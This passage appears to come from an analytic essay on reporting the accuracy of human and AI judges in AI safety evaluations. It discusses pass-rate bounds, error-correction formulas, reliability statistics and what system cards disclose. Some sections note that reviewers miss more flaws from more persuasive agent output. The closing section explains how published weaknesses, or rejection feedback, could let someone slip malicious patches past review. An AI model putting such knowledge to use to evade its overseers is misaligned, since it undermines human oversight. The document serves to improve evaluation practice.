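| Time allowed | Up to 20 minutes per patch; median 9 |
| AI help given | The agent's own summary of each patch |
| Share beyond the limit | 30 of the 100 patches |

Some of this list already appears in a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers who use human graders to state how many there were, how they were recruited and what qualifications they had. They also ask developers to describe the grading instructions, say whether grading was blind and how graders settled disagreements, and give an agreement statistic.

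The standard requires developers who use an AI grader to report whether they compared it with people or other AI graders, but it doesn't require them to report how often human graders are right. This omission is reasonable when experts grade work well within their competence. When the work is too hard for experts to grade reliably, close agreement between them and the AI grader may only mean that both miss the same flaws.

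Reporting time is not required either, although McCaslin and colleagues warn that rushed graders may be superficial or inconsistent, and they include an average of eight minutes per question in an example answer. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmark reports for AI models that interpret images. Of these, 49 give a human baseline (the score people get on the same test), but only one states a time limit for the people. Time limits matter because a baseline from people who had one minute per question is a poor guide to what careful reviewers can do.

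Papers often leave out agreement statistics too. Jafari and colleagues cite a review in which most of the major papers on training with human feedback gave none in their methods sections. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting checklist that comes closer to covering accuracy. Evaluators would define a correct answer, explain why their ground truth is valid, and describe how they trained and checked their judges.

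### Bounds on the pass rate

In the invented example, reviewers passed 63 of the 70 patches within their reliability limit and 27 of the 30 beyond it, for a reported pass rate of 90%. If the organisation treats the 30 patches beyond the limit as unknown, the share of acceptable patches ranges from 63%, if all 30 are flawed, to 93%, if all 30 are sound. This range doesn't allow for errors on the other 70.

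The organisation can narrow the range by getting better verdicts on some of the 30. Suppose experts with plenty of time examine ten chosen at random and find that six are sound and four are flawed. At least 69 patches are now acceptable and at most 89, with a best estimate of 81. If the experts and the 63 other passes are right, the original 90% is no longer possible.

Bounds are also useful when evaluators drop items. In the model answer by McCaslin and colleagues, graders discuss the responses they disagree on and exclude the 7% they cannot settle, which are probably among the hardest to judge. If there were 100 responses and 84 of the remaining 93 passed, the evaluators would report 90%, but the pass rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 84% to 91%.

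In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) reports that an AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given 210 short science answers to mark against ten-point checklists and produced unusable output for 30 of them. With a pass mark of five, its pass-or-fail decisions matched the answer key on 92.8% of the other 180. Counting the 30 failures as errors lowers the agreement rate to 79.5%.

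Developers already publish one-sided bounds. AI models refuse some dangerous questions, so their scores can understate what they can do. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it tests for dangerous biological knowledge, and calls the result a "conservative upper bound". *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary that quotes OpenAI on this, argues that the few large jumps in GPT-6 Astra's scores are probably artefacts of the adjustment. If OpenAI also published the scores with refusals counted as failures, readers could see how much of each jump comes from the adjustment.

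### Correcting for imperfect judges

If an organisation knows how often its reviewers err, it can estimate the true flaw rate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application* gives the starting point, a formula for how a judge's errors distort an observed rate. In the terms used here,

observed rejection rate = sensitivity × flaw rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − flaw rate).

Sensitivity in this formula is the share of flawed outputs that reviewers reject (the hit rate, not the d′ of signal detection theory). Specificity is the share of sound outputs that they accept. Solving for the flaw rate gives

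true flaw rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The correction works well for the 70 patches within the limit. Reviewers rejected seven of them (10%). With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimated flaw rate is 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%, which is about four patches. That leaves about 66 sound patches among the 70, and the range for all 100 moves from 63–93% to about 66–96%.

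Reviewers also rejected three of the 30 patches beyond the limit, or 10%. Their sensitivity there is 0.2 and their specificity is 0.9, so the estimated flaw rate is 0/0.1, or zero. One more rejection would have raised the estimate to 33%, and one fewer would have lowered it to −33%, which is impossible.

A larger batch helps only a little. With these reviewers, raising the observed rate from 10% to 12% raises the estimated flaw rate from 0 to 20%, because dividing by 0.1 multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten. Even with 1,000 such patches, an observed rate of 12% has a 95% interval of about 10% to 14%, so the estimated flaw rate could be from 0 to 40%.

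That calculation treats the reviewers' accuracy as known. Suppose the sensitivity of 0.2 comes from a test in which reviewers caught 10 of 50 known flaws. The true sensitivity could then plausibly be between 0.11 and 0.33. At an observed rate of 12%, a sensitivity of 0.33 gives an estimated flaw rate of 9%, while 0.11 gives an impossible 200%. The estimate also depends on specificity, and falls from 20% to zero if specificity is 0.88 instead of 0.90.

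The correction therefore breaks down on the hardest outputs, where reporting matters most. As flaws get harder to recognise, sensitivity plus specificity gets closer to 1. At exactly 1, the verdicts contain no information, so the formula divides by zero. The hardest outputs are also the least likely to have an answer key for measuring the two rates, so analysts have to use rates measured on easier or older work.

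Using a judge's error rates on one AI system to correct results for another can reverse a comparison between them. Suppose 20% of patches from both an old and a new coding agent are flawed, and reviewers accept 95% of sound patches from either. Reviewers catch 80% of the old agent's flawed patches but only 50% of the new agent's, which are more persuasive. They therefore reject 20% of the old agent's patches and 14% of the new agent's, so the new agent looks better. Correcting both figures with the error rates measured on the old agent gives estimated flaw rates of 20% and 12%, which widens the false gap from 6 to 8 percentage points. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that such comparisons are valid only if the judge has the same error rates for both systems, and advises evaluators to check judges separately for each system.

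Another method, called prediction-powered inference, avoids the division. Evaluators collect less trusted verdicts on every output and trusted verdicts on a random sample. They then add the average difference between the two in the sample to the less trusted result for all outputs. Suppose reviewers reject 12% of 1,000 hard patches. Experts examine a random 100 of those patches and find 21 flawed, while the reviewers rejected 12 of the same 100. The difference is 9 percentage points, so the corrected flaw rate is 12% plus 9 points, or 21%.

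This estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points, while the 100 expert verdicts alone would give 21% with a margin of about 8. These reviewers are so inaccurate that including their verdicts makes the estimate less precise, although some versions of the method would give those verdicts less weight. The method also performs poorly with very few labelled examples (here, the expert verdicts), according to a finding by Eyre and Madras cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

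### Choosing a statistic that describes the judge

Official American guidance so far covers tests of AI models rather than human judgments of outputs, but some of it applies to both. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, as NIST's *New Report* explains.

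The same distinction applies to overseers. Suppose a reviewer is right on 80 of 100 test patches and would give the same verdicts if asked again. The reviewer's accuracy on those patches is exactly 80%, but their accuracy on similar patches could be between about 72% and 88%. That range is what matters to someone relying on the reviewer's future work.

NIST also recommends mixed models, which are closely related to item response models and estimate each question's difficulty. When this method was applied to 22 AI models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty for the models. An organisation that sorts its items into difficulty bands should therefore base the bands on overseers' measured accuracy rather than on opinions about which items look hard.

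Mixed models can also distinguish two patterns that produce the same average. For example, AI models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On one task, they answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On the other, their answers to each question were less consistent, and the questions varied less in difficulty. In overseers, the first pattern would suggest that they reliably misjudge particular kinds of output, and the second that they make random mistakes a second reviewer could catch. NIST asks evaluators to disclose the assumptions behind whichever statistical model they use.

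A second NIST document, AI 800-2, was still a draft in March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, with one stage covering analysis and reporting.

Evaluators who want to report a judge's reliability can easily choose a statistic that measures something else. Zhu demonstrates this with KR-20, a coefficient that exam boards use to check whether the questions in a test rank people consistently. Evaluators may be tempted to use it because they can calculate it from a single judge's verdicts without an answer key. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on the science answers and 0.5231 for the answer key itself, which contains no errors. Anyone who treated KR-20 as a measure of the judge's reliability would therefore have given a perfect judge about the same mediocre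 score.

KR-20 depends mostly on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only the spread of quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Two other statistics from educational testing were also well below 1 for the error-free verdicts.

Using several human raters solves part of this problem, because analysts can then measure differences between raters. But reliability still depends on how much the outputs vary in quality. If rater error has a variance of 0.5, the same raters have a reliability of 0.50 on outputs whose quality has a variance of 0.5, and 0.80 on outputs whose quality has a variance of 2. Zhu recommends publishing the spread of the scored material beside any reliability figure, along with the same statistic computed on the answer key.

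Zhu's most useful recommendation is to report false acceptances and false rejections separately for each checklist line. Claude Haiku 4.5 credited an answer with a missing point 10.4% of the time and overlooked a point that was present only 0.1% of the time. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team would know which lines to rewrite. Zhu studied one AI judge on answers built for the experiment, so these rates don't measure how often human reviewers err. Reporting the same rates for human reviewers would give a simple measure of how difficult each line is for them to judge.

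### What system cards disclose

When developers release an AI model, they usually publish a system card, or model report, that describes how they tested it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were detailed. McCaslin and colleagues published the standard after the reports came out.

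OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its best-documented test, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. All three reports missed the same seven criteria, which included giving an example question and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which left out the most important comparison, with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Test format also affected how models compared. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct option, but when the test's makers required every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

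Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes human judges in detail in some places and thinly in others. Its section on crowd workers says they choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. It covers their pay and working conditions but not their number, qualifications, agreement or accuracy.

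Anthropic discloses more about the specialists who tested whether the model could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It publishes their rubric and plots each expert's rating separately. The ratings differ widely. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, which matches a 3 on the rubric's scale from 0 to 4. A third gave it 0, meaning no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Their average would be 2, which none of them gave. Anthropic does not report an agreement statistic or explain why the third expert disagreed.

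In another exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in AI models, designed ways to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the work of plant disease specialists from that of general microbiologists. This could mean that AI had largely closed the gap in expertise, as Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise believe, or that the graders could not distinguish good plans from merely plausible ones. Including a few plans with known faults would have helped show which explanation was right. Anthropic also observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

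A safety conclusion sometimes rests on the judgment of very few people. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covers whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. Even a unanimous answer from 16 randomly chosen people would be consistent with up to about 17% of their colleagues disagreeing.

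At OpenAI, people supply test material as well as judgements. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some of which came from people trying to provoke unsafe behaviour. The difficulty of such a test depends on the skill of the people who wrote the requests, so their expertise and the time they had are also worth reporting.

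Evaluations that use AI judges instead of people need these disclosures too. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a commentary, points out that the AI evaluators in that card came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### Cost, false precision and exposed weaknesses

An organisation needs roughly 400 patches with known answers to estimate accuracy within about eight percentage points for flawed and sound patches in each of two difficulty bands. At half an hour of expert time per patch, this takes about 200 hours, plus time for regular updates. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers often write these reports under intense commercial time pressure.

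The rest of the disclosure takes much less work. An organisation already knows who its reviewers were, how long they had and whether they used AI, so it can report this in a few sentences. An organisation without the resources to create an answer key can say that it has not measured its reviewers' accuracy, which would at least stop readers from assuming that it had. 200 hours is a small amount of time to spend on an evaluation that decides whether a powerful model is safe to release.

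A reliability limit also looks more exact than it is. The range of 63% to 93% depends on counting exactly 30 patches as beyond the limit, and the estimated difficulties of single patches are very uncertain. If 20 patches are really beyond the limit and reviewers passed 18 of them, the range is 72% to 92%. If the number is 40 and they passed 36, the range is 54% to 94%. The organisation should publish the range for more than one plausible limit, though any of these ranges is less misleading than 90% alone. The problem is worse for the correction formula, where one rejected patch can change the result by 33 points, so nobody should publish a corrected rate without its margin of error.

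The hardest objection to answer is that a detailed report shows where weak work will pass. Someone trying to slip a malicious patch into a project would benefit from knowing that its reviewers catch only 20% of flaws in code that handles simultaneous users. McCaslin and colleagues face a similar problem with details that could help someone make a weapon. They suggest omitting them from the public report, showing them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body.

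For human oversight, an organisation could publish the share of outputs beyond the limit and the resulting range, and tell only the independent body which kinds of output these are. Customers would then know how far to trust the overall result but not which outputs to recheck. Customers who depend on a particular kind of output, such as a hospital using the agent's scheduling code, would need to be given the details in confidence. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because anyone who can submit many patches can learn from the rejections what the reviewers miss.
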